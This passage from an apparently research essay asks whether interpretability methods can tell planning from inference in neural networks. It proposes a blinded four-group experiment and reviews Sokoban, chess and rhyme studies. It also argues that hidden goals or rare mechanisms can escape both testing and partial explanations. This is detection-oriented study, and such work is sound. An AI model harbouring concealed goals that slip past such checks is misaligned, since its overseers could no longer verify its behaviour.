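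The strongest evidence for planning combines all three methods with knowledge of how the network was trained and what its outputs control. The Sokoban studies are therefore more convincing than the chess and rhyming studies, even though they use similar probes and interventions.

### An experiment with the algorithm held fixed

Because planning and inference can use the same calculation, researchers could test these methods directly. They could train networks to do that calculation, with the fixed outcome representing past evidence in some networks and a desired future in others, and ask an investigator to tell the two groups apart.

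The walker on three squares would be a suitable example if its moves always succeeded. Of the eight possible sequences of three moves, three end on square 3, and two of those begin with a move to the right. If a random walker is known to have ended on square 3, the probability that it went right first is therefore 2/3. A planner that wants to end there, and gets the standard bonus for randomness, should also go right first with probability 2/3.

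The training method needs to vary separately from the purpose. Otherwise an investigator might detect the traces of reinforcement learning and mistake them for a goal. That gives four groups of networks:

| | Trained on correct answers | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| "At 3" is a past sighting | Predicts the moves in records of walks that ended there | Earns reward for accurate estimates of those moves |
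| "At 3" is a wish | Copies the moves of an existing planner | Earns reward for getting there |

All four groups should learn the same probabilities. The investigator would see each network's weights and activations, but not its label, and would have to sort the networks by row. With 50 networks split evenly at random, guessing would get 35 or more right only about 0.3% of the time, so real success would be easy to distinguish from luck. An investigator who could sort the networks only by column would have learned to detect a training method.

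No experiment is needed if a single network receives exactly the same input in both uses, because its activations are then identical and no method that looks only at them can tell the uses apart. This applies to a Decision Transformer, which is trained on returns that were actually achieved and later given the return the user wants. Networks trained separately for each use could differ, but nothing in the task guarantees that they do.

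The test is fairer if it allows contrary reports to weaken evidence but not goals. If the sighting on square 3 comes from an observer who is right 90% of the time, the probability of "right first" is 62.5%, and it should fall back to 50% if a second, equally reliable observer denies the sighting. A planner given an equally reliable forecast that it will fail has no reason to give up its goal, so its probability of "right first" should stay at 2/3. Researchers could find the internal variable for "at 3" in each network and check whether contrary reports weaken it.

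None of the studies of beliefs, Sokoban, chess or rhyme described above makes this comparison in its main experiments, though other studies may have. We therefore can't infer from their success at finding beliefs and plans how often their methods would mistake one use for the other. The networks could be tiny, so the computing power needed is a poor reason not to run the test.

### What the explained part leaves out

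Even a method that passed this test would apply only to the part of a network that researchers had explained. If one circuit accounts for most of a network's behavior, the network could still contain another that acts rarely.

In their chess study, Jenner and colleagues reasonably kept only puzzles that the network solved, since they needed to know which future moves to look for. But this excluded every case in which the network looked ahead correctly but then chose a more cautious move. Using nearly the same filters, Sandmann and colleagues counted 8,648 of these failures and 23,601 solved puzzles, so the failures were not especially rare.

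The training objective also didn't favor the override. On the puzzles the network failed, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had supplied its training targets, and the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Positions like these probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and carried it over to positions where it leads to the wrong move. A supposedly goal-free predictor could acquire a preference in the same way, and its training objective would not reveal it.

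Much more remains unexplained in language models. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems. In the other half, the model may have improvised, which would support the claim that it wasn't planning, or it may have planned with features that their substitute model didn't capture, which would undermine that claim.

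More testing is of limited help in finding a second mechanism that rarely acts. If the mechanism acts on one question in 100,000, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen questions has a 97% chance of missing it. A test would need about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one on which the mechanism acts, and the investigator would still have to notice that something unusual had happened. If the mechanism acts only under conditions that never occur in testing, no number of test questions is enough.

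Explanations based on weights handle this problem better. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an analysis like Lindsey and colleagues' is valid only for the prompt it traces, while an account of the weights applies to every input. But their own account is incomplete because they could not label 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, and one of those could contain a rule that matters only on unusual boards.
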